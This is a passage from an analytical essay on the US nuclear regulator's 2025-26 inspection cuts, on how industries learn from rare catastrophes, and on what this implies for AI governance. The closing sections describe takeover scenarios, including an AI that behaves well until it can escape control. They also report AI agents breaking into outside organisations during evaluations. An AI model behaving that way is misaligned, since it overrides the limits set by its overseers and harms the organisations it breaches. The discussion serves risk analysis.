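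The extra attention to safety faded. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro thinks outside pressure eases as the press and public move on, and early success in preventing a repeat gives people a false sense of security. Managers also have to catch up on the work on efficiency and new products that a serious error interrupted. Staff turnover makes forgetting easier, and an American engineer who was 30 at the time of Three Mile Island is now 77.

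A return to patents does not prove that a company has forgotten anything, because a company that overreacted to its error should relax again. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* quotes Polidoro as saying that a period without serious errors "is not justification for weakening focus on safety". That is too strong as a general rule, because a factory that used to have twenty injuries a year and has had none for five years has good evidence of improvement. But core melts are so rare that most decades would pass without one in the United States even if safety had got worse.

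### The American retreat of the 1990s

Owners had a strong financial reason to want the rules relaxed. Rust and Rothwell, cited in The Nation, estimated that the changes after Three Mile Island eliminated more than 90 per cent of the profits owners could expect from running their existing plants. The magazine, which is hostile to the industry, reports that the Congress elected in 1994 moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half and restrict its inspections. NRC fines fell in the late 1990s, after Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico threatened deep cuts unless the agency's chairman, Shirley Jackson, went easier on the industry.

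Oversight also changed for reasons other than complacency. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, writes in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that critics considered the agency's old system for grading plants inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque. In 2000 the NRC replaced it with the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades the problems inspectors find by how much risk they add. A plant owner could reasonably welcome the new system without wanting a weaker regulator.

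Routine inspection then increased again. The new system began with about 2,165 hours a year at each site, and *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* notes that the figure peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. By then the NRC had dealt with the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse and had reconsidered plant security after the attacks of September 2001. The requirement later fell to 2,012 hours. This looks like the drug companies' cycle, although the attacks would have added some inspections however well the plants were run.

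### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission", on 23 May 2025. Its main complaint was that the NRC had "failed to license new reactors" (quoted in FedScoop's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission has IT recs to address*). It required decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on licence renewals within 12, according to POWER (2026). It also told the agency to remove unnecessary burdens from its inspections. Congress had already asked for more efficient oversight in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024.

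In February 2026 King asked the commissioners to approve changes that, together with others already made or planned, would cut routine inspection by 38 per cent. Nilsen put the proposed cut at 40 per cent in her CNN report *Trump has undermined the agency*. She found that inspection of emergency preparedness would fall by 56 per cent, security by 48 per cent and reactor safety by 30 per cent.

The commissioners adopted the plan on 25 March (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A 38 per cent cut would reduce the hours for a typical two-reactor site from 2,012 to about 1,250, roughly half the peak.

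King's staff had wanted to abolish the team inspection that checks whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The commissioners softened this part of the plan by keeping the inspection, with a smaller team that visits every three years.

The NRC commissioners cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the staff wanted to reduce them from 280 hours a year to 175. At the urging of the chairman, Ho Nieh, the commissioners instead approved one 175-hour inspection every three years. That averages 58 hours a year, 79 per cent less than before. Crowell had called yearly contact on engineering essential, and Marzano had also argued for keeping it in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026).

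The plan also ends the separate inspection of flood protection and moves its contents into inspections of weather protection and equipment. King says that the procedures overlapped, and that this one and several others had generally found few problems. Merging them may be sensible, but a flood inspection would usually find few problems even if it were very important, and a defect such as a missing seal does no harm until there is a flood.

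In early April the NRC's commissioners agreed that the agency would stop leading mock attacks on nuclear plants by 2028. Plant owners will run the drills while the NRC observes, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

On 1 July the NRC proposed to rewrite much of its licensing system. The proposal contains 17 measures in 553 pages, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. One measure would define the events in a plant's design basis so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". Designers need a limit on the events they plan for, but someone has to judge which are credible, and before the Fukushima accident TEPCO's managers doubted the tsunami estimate that proved about right. On the same day the agency proposed to drop the rule that radiation doses must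 be as low as reasonably achievable, while keeping its numerical dose limits. Nieh expected the commissioners to consider the final licensing rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, will also do less. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that a rule published on 17 November limits it to the reviews the law requires, with a focus on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The commissioners will no longer have to send it applications for licence renewal. The committee will also lose its regular reviews of the agency's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

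The NRC expects this to save less than $400,000 a year. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, has welcomed the rule. The committee does not guarantee safety, since it received Michelson's analysis before the accident at Three Mile Island. But the right to an answer within 90 days costs very little to keep, and it is useful against delays like the one Michelson met at Babcock & Wilcox.

### Fewer staff and closer political control

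The NRC's staff fell by 16 per cent, from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that favours the changes, attributes these figures to GAO, the auditing office of Congress. The NRC dismissed only four people, and about nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned. Crowell told senators in May that the losses included the most experienced staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

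The longer decline in staff happened partly because the agency had fewer applications to review. GAO's *Strategic Human Capital Management* (2017) describes how the agency hired for a wave of new reactors that mostly never came, then began shrinking after 2011. The recent departures are harder to explain that way, because the agency now expects more applications.

Energy Department officials have joined a board that steers the NRC's reforms, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, and the White House budget office can now review reactor safety rules. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that the United States no longer has an independent regulator, and compared the danger to that in Japan before Fukushima. She overstates the case, since commissioners can still publish objections, as Crowell and Marzano did. But the Energy Department promotes nuclear power,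 and Congress was right to separate that job from regulation in 1974.

### The case for fewer inspections

Defenders of the cuts have good data. King reports that the annual number of precursors has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Scrams have risen slightly in recent years, but their average since 2020 is still about half that of the system's first five years. Findings above the lowest grade of significance were about 70 per cent less common after 2015 than before, though he attributes part of the drop to changed thresholds for security. Ninety of the 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

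Inspection probably also has diminishing returns. Inspectors should find a plant's obvious faults in the first hundred hours, and after two thousand hours they may be finding only clerical errors. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, told staff that inspections of security, radiation protection and emergency preparedness take a lot of time and produce few findings, because owners now run those programmes well. Each plant will keep its two resident inspectors. INPO, which is more intrusive than most industry bodies, will keep inspecting the large plants, though several start-ups have not joined it.

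Slow licensing also does harm, because while a sound reactor waits for a licence, its owner pays interest, and the electricity comes from other power stations, many of which burn gas or coal. That is a better argument for faster licensing than for fewer inspections. The NRC recently approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. But licensing and inspection compete for staff, and the commissioners expect the agency's resources to move from oversight to licensing. Crowell recalled that investigators of Three Mile Island had criticised the NRC for being preoccupied with licensing new plants and neglecting those already running.

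GAO found that most of the NRC officials and outside parties it consulted were not concerned about the agency's ability to ensure safety. Even the anonymous NRC employee who criticised the cuts to CNN did not expect them to cause another major accident. Their opinions deserve some weight because they know the plants. But GAO also thought it was too soon to tell whether the agency's new efficiencies had made up for the staff it lost.

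The savings from reduced oversight are small compared with the cost of an accident. Nieh told senators that changes under the ADVANCE Act had saved about $9 million and 40 full-time posts in oversight, according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*. If core melts occur at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and cost $100 billion each, 95 reactors have an expected accident cost of $950 million a year. A 1 per cent rise in the accident rate would cancel a yearly saving of $9 million.

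If the accident rate is 10⁻⁵ and an accident costs $10 billion because the containment holds, the expected cost is only $9.5 million a year. The accident rate would have to almost double before the added cost cancelled the saving from cutting inspections. Owners also save the staff time they would have spent on inspections, which makes the cuts more attractive. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, so judging whether the cuts save money overall requires better evidence of how inspections affect the accident rate.

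### Did inspection produce the good record?

King argues that plants need less inspection because their performance improved much faster than inspection hours fell. But the NRC was inspecting heavily while performance improved, so inspections may have helped to produce the improvement, and a steady programme that worked would lead to the same pattern. King acknowledges that nobody can calculate exactly how many hours are needed.

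The record since the peak slightly supports the defenders. Inspection requirements have fallen by about a sixth, and precursors did not rise significantly between 2015 and 2024, so a modest cut seems to have done no great harm. The new cut is more than twice as large, and its effects may be slow to appear because the equipment and habits that plants acquired under stricter inspection will last for years.

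Marzano objects to judging engineering inspections by the significance of what they find. They are meant to show how close equipment is to failing, so a successful inspection finds a fault while it is still minor. He says recent inspections have found inadequate maintenance, weak testing and poor management of ageing parts. If the owner corrects such a fault, it appears in the statistics as a minor finding, and the inspection looks like a poor use of time.

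The number of findings also depends on how hard inspectors look. Minor findings fell to a low in 2020, which King attributes to the pandemic's disruption of inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. Changes in the NRC's guidance, and in how inspectors interpreted the threshold for recording a problem, also affected the number of minor findings, so King gives them less weight than scrams and precursors.

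Changes in how the NRC records and counts problems will make plant performance hard to judge over the next few years. The NRC has raised the threshold for recording a minor problem, so its reports will contain fewer of them even if nothing at the plants changes. In January the commissioners also decided that certain problems of low significance would no longer count towards a plant's performance category if the owner found them first (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). This sensibly rewards candour, but it will also tend to put more plants in the top category.

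### Evidence that could settle it

The NRC could have cut inspections at half the plants first and compared the two groups after a few years. Instead it cut them at every plant at once and lost that comparison, as it had with the reforms after Three Mile Island. It could still send full-size teams to a few randomly chosen plants for the old number of hours, and check how many of the serious faults they found were already in the owners' records. If the owners had found nearly all of them, the hours it cut were adding little.

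Precursors could reveal a decline in safety much sooner than core melts. The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, so it should expect about 22 in three years if nothing changes. Suppose it promised now to restore the inspections if the three-year total reached 32. The chance of reaching 32 would be about 3 per cent if the underlying rate stayed the same, 61 per cent if it rose by half and 98 per cent if it doubled.

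Crowell asked the staff to explain by the end of 2026 how they would assess the changes, with examples of results that would show harm. The commissioners' decision allows the agency to restore inspections after "a significant decline in safety performance", but does not define such a decline. A definition is most useful if written before the results arrive, because afterwards people can argue that a bad year was bad luck.

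The decision does require several reviews. One will examine the new engineering inspection 24 months after it starts, when about a third of the plants may not yet have been inspected under it. Marzano had also wanted the NRC to assess the wider changes in December 2029, when it would have more evidence from a full three-year cycle.

Precursor counts would still miss hidden faults like the one at Davis-Besse, and if fewer people looked for such faults, the count could fall even as the danger grew. Random inspections would therefore be worth their cost even if every published indicator stayed good.

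## Technologies whose worst failure may happen only once

If the American inspection cuts turn out to be a mistake, the NRC can restore the inspections after an accident. The accident would do harm, but the nuclear industry has learned much of what it knows about severe accidents by surviving them. If a technology's worst failure killed everyone, or left nobody able to change anything, its users could not correct their mistake afterward.

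The worry rests on an argument with four steps:

1. People can learn to prevent a failure by experiencing it only if they survive it, notice it, can trace its causes, see enough cases to tell causes from chance, and have time to change before the next one.
2. Some technologies could fail in a way that nobody survives, or that permanently ends people's control over what happens next.
3. Nobody can learn to prevent such a failure by experiencing it.
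4. Whatever people know about preventing it must come from smaller failures, tests, models and other technologies, and is only as good as their resemblance to the failure itself.

The logic is hard to fault. Disagreements about a particular technology are usually about whether it could fail so badly, or how much people can learn from its smaller failures.

### How nuclear power meets the conditions

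| Condition | Airliners | Reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable | A crash kills hundreds of people at most, and the industry carries on | Society survived all three accidents, though Italy gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl |
| Visible | A crash is hard to hide | The Soviet Union hid the 1975 accident at Leningrad; officials did not know at first that the core at Three Mile Island had melted |
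| Attributable | Investigators can usually examine wreckage and flight recorders | Experts took six years to correct their account of Chernobyl; radiation limited inspections at Fukushima |
| Numerous | Tens of millions of flights | Three major accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years |
| Time to change | Designs stay similar for decades, so old lessons still apply | Gaps of seven and 25 years between accidents; some American repairs took 14 years |

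The nuclear industry's main difficulty is that it has had few serious accidents to learn from, which is why regulators turned to near misses and risk models. It also had less time between accidents to make changes than the dates suggest. When Chernobyl exploded in 1986, American plant owners were only halfway through the work that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

People can partly repair most of these shortcomings, as the Soviet Union did when it opened its files on Chernobyl, but nobody can make up for a failure that leaves no survivors.

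### Questions that experiments can't answer

People can sometimes learn from an experiment instead of an accident. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, explained why this often fails. He used "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer.

One of his examples was whether a radiation dose of 150 millirem causes mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the mutation rate should rise by half a per cent. Detecting a change that small with 95 per cent confidence would take about eight billion mice.

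Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers then put at around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted the figure because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. Checking it directly might mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Even that would not settle the matter, because there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no accident if the estimate were right.

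Engineers can run a full-size jet engine until something breaks, but they can't test a large dam that way, or wait a century for its weaknesses to appear before building the next one. Weinberg thought scientists should answer the questions they could, and that hearings like those for reactor licences should deal with the rest, with each side questioning the other's experts. He acknowledged the objection that the public's representatives at such hearings usually know less than the company's.

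A letter to the same journal, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, pointed out that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for final catastrophes because better instruments might one day show what a low dose of radiation does to mice, but no advance would let anyone run a final catastrophe as an experiment and report the result.

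The first American regulators had a milder version of this problem, since they had no reactor accidents to study. According to *Book Review: Safe Enough?*, a forum post about a history of nuclear risk, they imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen and asked designers to prove that a plant would withstand it. This is a sensible start, but its success depends on what people consider realistic, as TEPCO found.

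### Perrow and the high-reliability theorists

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have disasters however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways their designers did not foresee. The systems are also tightly coupled, which means one failure quickly causes the next and people have little time to step in. Three Mile Island was his leading example.

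Some invented numbers show how this could happen. If 1,000 parts of a plant can fail, they form about 166 million groups of three. Suppose each group has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of failing together and melting the core. Each combination would be too unlikely to justify studying on its own, but together they would cause a meltdown about once in 6,000 reactor-years.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful after studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. These high-reliability theorists found that some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Such organisations treat small errors as warnings, keep spare staff and equipment, and in an emergency defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank.

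The two sides struggled to find evidence that would settle their disagreement. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan collected alarming near misses with American nuclear weapons. The weapons nearly went off but did not, which a reader can take as proof of either luck or good protection.

The theories conflict less than they seem to, because any accident with a constant chance of happening will eventually happen. At a rate of one core melt per 1,000 reactor-years, the world's 400 reactors would have one every two and a half years on average, compared with one every 2,500 years at a rate of one per million. Good management might account for the difference. The fall in scrams at American plants supports the high-reliability theorists, but it is weak evidence about rare combinations of faults.

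Perrow's pessimism is more convincing when a single failure could be catastrophic. A technology with a 0.1 per cent chance per year of destroying civilisation has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so within a century and a 63 per cent chance within a thousand years. Good management could lower the annual risk, but people would have to keep it low indefinitely, and organisations tend to relax after years without an accident. In *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Perrow asked whether some systems are so dangerous that nobody should be allowed to build them.

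Governments have sometimes acted before a disaster forced them to. *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), by Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, examined American regulation of nuclear reactors, toxic chemicals, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. According to *And Grappling With Its Risks* in The Scientist, Morone and Woodhouse had expected to find that the government had botched the job, but instead found "a surprisingly intelligent process". In the 1970s, for example, biologists voluntarily held off on certain genetic engineering experiments, then relaxed their limits as the evidence came in. They learned without a disaster, though each time they relaxed a limit they were running a small trial that they expected to survive.

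*On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (Downer, 2019) adds that people learn little from Perrow's kind of accident. Investigators of Three Mile Island already knew that valves can stick and indicators can be misleading, and the same combination of faults might not recur even if the plant ran for another ten thousand years. Downer is right that an exact repeat is unlikely, but much of the sequence had already happened at Davis-Besse, so engineers can still learn from the general pattern.

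### Why reactors can't copy airliners

Airliners are also very complex, yet they hardly ever crash because of a technical fault. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) concludes that tests and models alone could not have made them so reliable, and that the methods responsible will be much harder for other industries to copy than most people think.

Downer's essay *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes a "march of nines". To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to foresee nearly everything that might break it in that time. To reach 100,000 hours, they have to foresee events ten times as rare. The critical systems of modern airliners go more than a billion hours between failures, and no test programme can reproduce everything that might happen in a billion hours.

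The aviation industry closed the gap by learning from its crashes. In 1988 a Boeing 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage over Hawaii because its designers had misunderstood how aluminium weakens around a particular arrangement of rivets in salty air, a combination they had never tested. Downer calls such failures "epistemic" or "rational" accidents because they come from a belief that was reasonable but wrong. After such an accident, engineers can correct the belief and check every similar aircraft.

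A lesson from one aircraft helps only if others are similar. Manufacturers kept much the same basic design for decades and delayed or gave up promising new materials and layouts, so what they learned from one model still applied to the next.

The nuclear industry lacks the experience to do the same. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, more than five times as long as all the world's reactors have run in total, and that experience is spread over many designs. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) argues that people trust reactor safety assessments because other engineering claims prove right every day. Bridges stand and cars start as engineers said they would, but nobody can confirm a claim of one accident in a million reactor-years.

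This argument is strong against the very low accident rates that manufacturers claim but weaker against reactors in general. A country may accept one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years if the containment will probably hold. Reactor operators also learn from failures much smaller than a core melt, and some countries, notably France, built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs.

Downer's argument is stronger for a technology that could do global damage. In the 1990s a German company altered a common soil bacterium to turn crop waste into alcohol. Researchers in Oregon added it to soil containing wheat plants, and the plants died within two weeks. According to Downer, the American regulator's usual tests used sterile soil and would not have revealed the danger. One of the researchers, Elaine Ingham, later suggested that the bacterium might have spread around the world and destroyed crops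 if field trials had gone ahead.

Other scientists attacked her account, and she withdrew a claim that the regulator had formally approved the trials. The death of wheat plants in a laboratory does not show that a modified organism would displace its wild relatives everywhere, so the danger may have been small. But the only way to test directly whether it would spread worldwide was to release it.

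### What survivors can't see in their own history

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) shows why it is a mistake to judge the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone from the fact that none has happened. Only living people can examine the record, so no one will ever find such a catastrophe in it.

If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption while people were evolving, about 500 would escape one. If people had a 10 per cent chance of surviving an eruption, they would survive on about 50 of the other planets. Of the 550 planets with people left to study the past, only 50, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their history, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high.

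If P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of survivors who have one in their past is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). This share approaches zero as Q does, for any P below 1. Survivors would therefore find no final catastrophes in their history whether their planet was very safe or very dangerous.

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had caused more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues object that if a collision had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to make the argument. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom showed that people can sometimes find evidence that does not depend on their own survival, in this case the ages of planets. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before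 a disaster could reach them, but the Earth formed relatively late. From this they estimated that such disasters occur naturally less than once per billion years.

Ćirković and colleagues deal mainly with natural hazards. The selection effect they describe hardly matters for reactors, because even Chernobyl left plenty of people alive to record the accident. It matters more for technologies that could kill nearly everyone.

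Survival may still be some evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks a new technology is equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction within a century. If she survives the century, ordinary Bayesian reasoning raises her confidence in the lower figure from 50 to 66 per cent. Philosophers disagree about whether she should make this adjustment, since she could not have observed extinction. Even if she should, she has learned rather little from a century of survival.

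### What writers on AI have concluded

Bostrom had already argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work against threats to humanity such as a badly programmed superintelligence. He concluded that people have to foresee them and pay for precautions. Nuclear regulators have seldom managed this, though Sweden did with its filtered vents.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers can test an AI system only while it is too weak to take over, and will then depend on it behaving the same way once it is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe. Steven Adler explains in a review of the book that engineers can only approximate the atmosphere of Mars in their tests, and a craft that meets something unexpected there may crash.

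Yudkowsky and Soares use Chernobyl to illustrate a process that feeds on itself, moves faster than operators can react and leaves little margin between normal operation and disaster. They add that nuclear engineers understood their reactors far better than AI developers understand their systems.

The comparison is apt in one respect, because a control-rod fault that seemed harmless in ordinary operation proved disastrous when the reactor was in an unusual state. But tests at Ignalina had already revealed the fault, so Chernobyl is better evidence that organisations ignore test results than that tests miss such faults.

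Other writers have looked to the nuclear industry's institutions as models for governing AI. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and make recommendations to AI industry bodies and national regulators. They think voluntary bodies can do important work because the companies have the expertise. INPO's history supports this, although at Peach Bottom INPO had to rely on the NRC's authority to close the plant.

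Thomas (2026) proposes in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Congress require the leading AI companies to join a body based on FINRA, through which more than 3,000 American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The new body would write safety rules, fine members and suspend dangerous models, and a government agency could overrule it. Thomas argues that a company that tests for longer now loses customers to its rivals, and that binding all the companies to the same rules would remove that disadvantage.

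Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. Companies would submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept the general form but worry about who would pay for it and whether companies could limit what it saw. An inspector at a nuclear plant can at least compare it with the best plant she has seen, but they warn that nobody has a settled science for measuring how dangerous AI systems are.

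Another proposal is shared liability, in which AI companies would help pay for a catastrophe that one of them caused. Thomas objects that each company would have to bargain privately with the others over safety, and might take more risks if others shared the bill. The nuclear industry already has such an arrangement. Private insurance stops at $500 million per policy, and under the Price-Anderson Act the other reactor owners pay for most of the layer above, about $15 billion from 95 reactors at about $158 million each. Thomas cites nuclear insurance to show the limits of private cover, but mistakenly says the government insures that layer.

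Shared liability gives companies a reason to watch one another, but it could not compensate anyone after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue or pay. Some lawyers have proposed making companies pay damages for near misses instead. Thomas replies that courts or legislators would first have to define a near miss. The NRC can define one for reactors only because it has a computer model of each plant and a numerical threshold.

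Wisakanto and colleagues tried to build something comparable in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). An assessor lists the ways an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, traces the steps from each one to its effects on society, and estimates broad ranges for likelihood and severity. The assessor has to write down their assumptions, which is useful even when the estimates are guesses.

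Estimates of how likely an AI system is to fail will likely be guesses for some time, because it has no equivalent of valves and pumps, whose long service records give engineers their failure rates. Shared causes of failure are also a bigger problem than in a nuclear plant, because a million copies of an AI model could all have the same flaw from the start.

### Does the comparison hold?

Nuclear engineers know the physics well enough to calculate how much heat the fuel will produce an hour after an emergency shutdown, even in a reactor that nobody has built. AI developers train their systems on large amounts of data and then have to test them to find out what they can do, so the developers are less able to foresee a failure that has never happened.

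Reactors also change slowly. An operator can apply a lesson to the same plant for 40 years, while an AI company may replace its model within months. Thomas notes that rules written for one generation of models would need substantial revision for the next. But an AI company can correct a fault within days in every copy of a model it hosts, far faster than plant owners can refit their reactors. AI companies have plenty of experience to learn from, as airlines do, but they lack the stable designs that made airlines' experience so valuable.

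The leading AI companies meet some of the conditions that helped INPO succeed. There are perhaps a dozen such companies, and their engineers could judge one another's work. But most American power companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost nothing by helping one another, whereas an AI company can gain customers when a rival delays a model for safety tests. The NRC can also shut down a nuclear plant, and the United States has no AI regulator with comparable power.

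These differences might matter less if AI causes harm gradually. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations will take decades to adopt AI fully, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. People would then see many smaller failures and could respond to them as they have with earlier technologies. On this view, AI is closer to aviation than to a technology with a single final failure, and preparing to recover from accidents is more useful than trying to foresee the worst one.

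That view is plausible for most of the harm AI might do, such as fraud or bad medical advice, because such harm is visible, common and survivable. But it holds only if small failures come first and resemble the large ones.

If losses from AI accidents followed the same distribution as nuclear losses since 1980, with an exponent of 0.55, about 2 per cent of accidents would be at least 1,000 times as costly as the smallest one counted. Dozens of smaller accidents would usually come before one that bad, but there would be about a 20 per cent chance of meeting one among the first ten. If the worst failures came from a different process, such as an AI system that behaved well only until it could escape control, the smaller accidents might give no warning.

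The AI industry may already have had some precursors. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. People survived, noticed and could investigate these failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. Scoring them as the NRC scores a stuck valve would require estimating the chance that they could have led to a catastrophe, and people who disagree about AI's dangers would give very different estimates.
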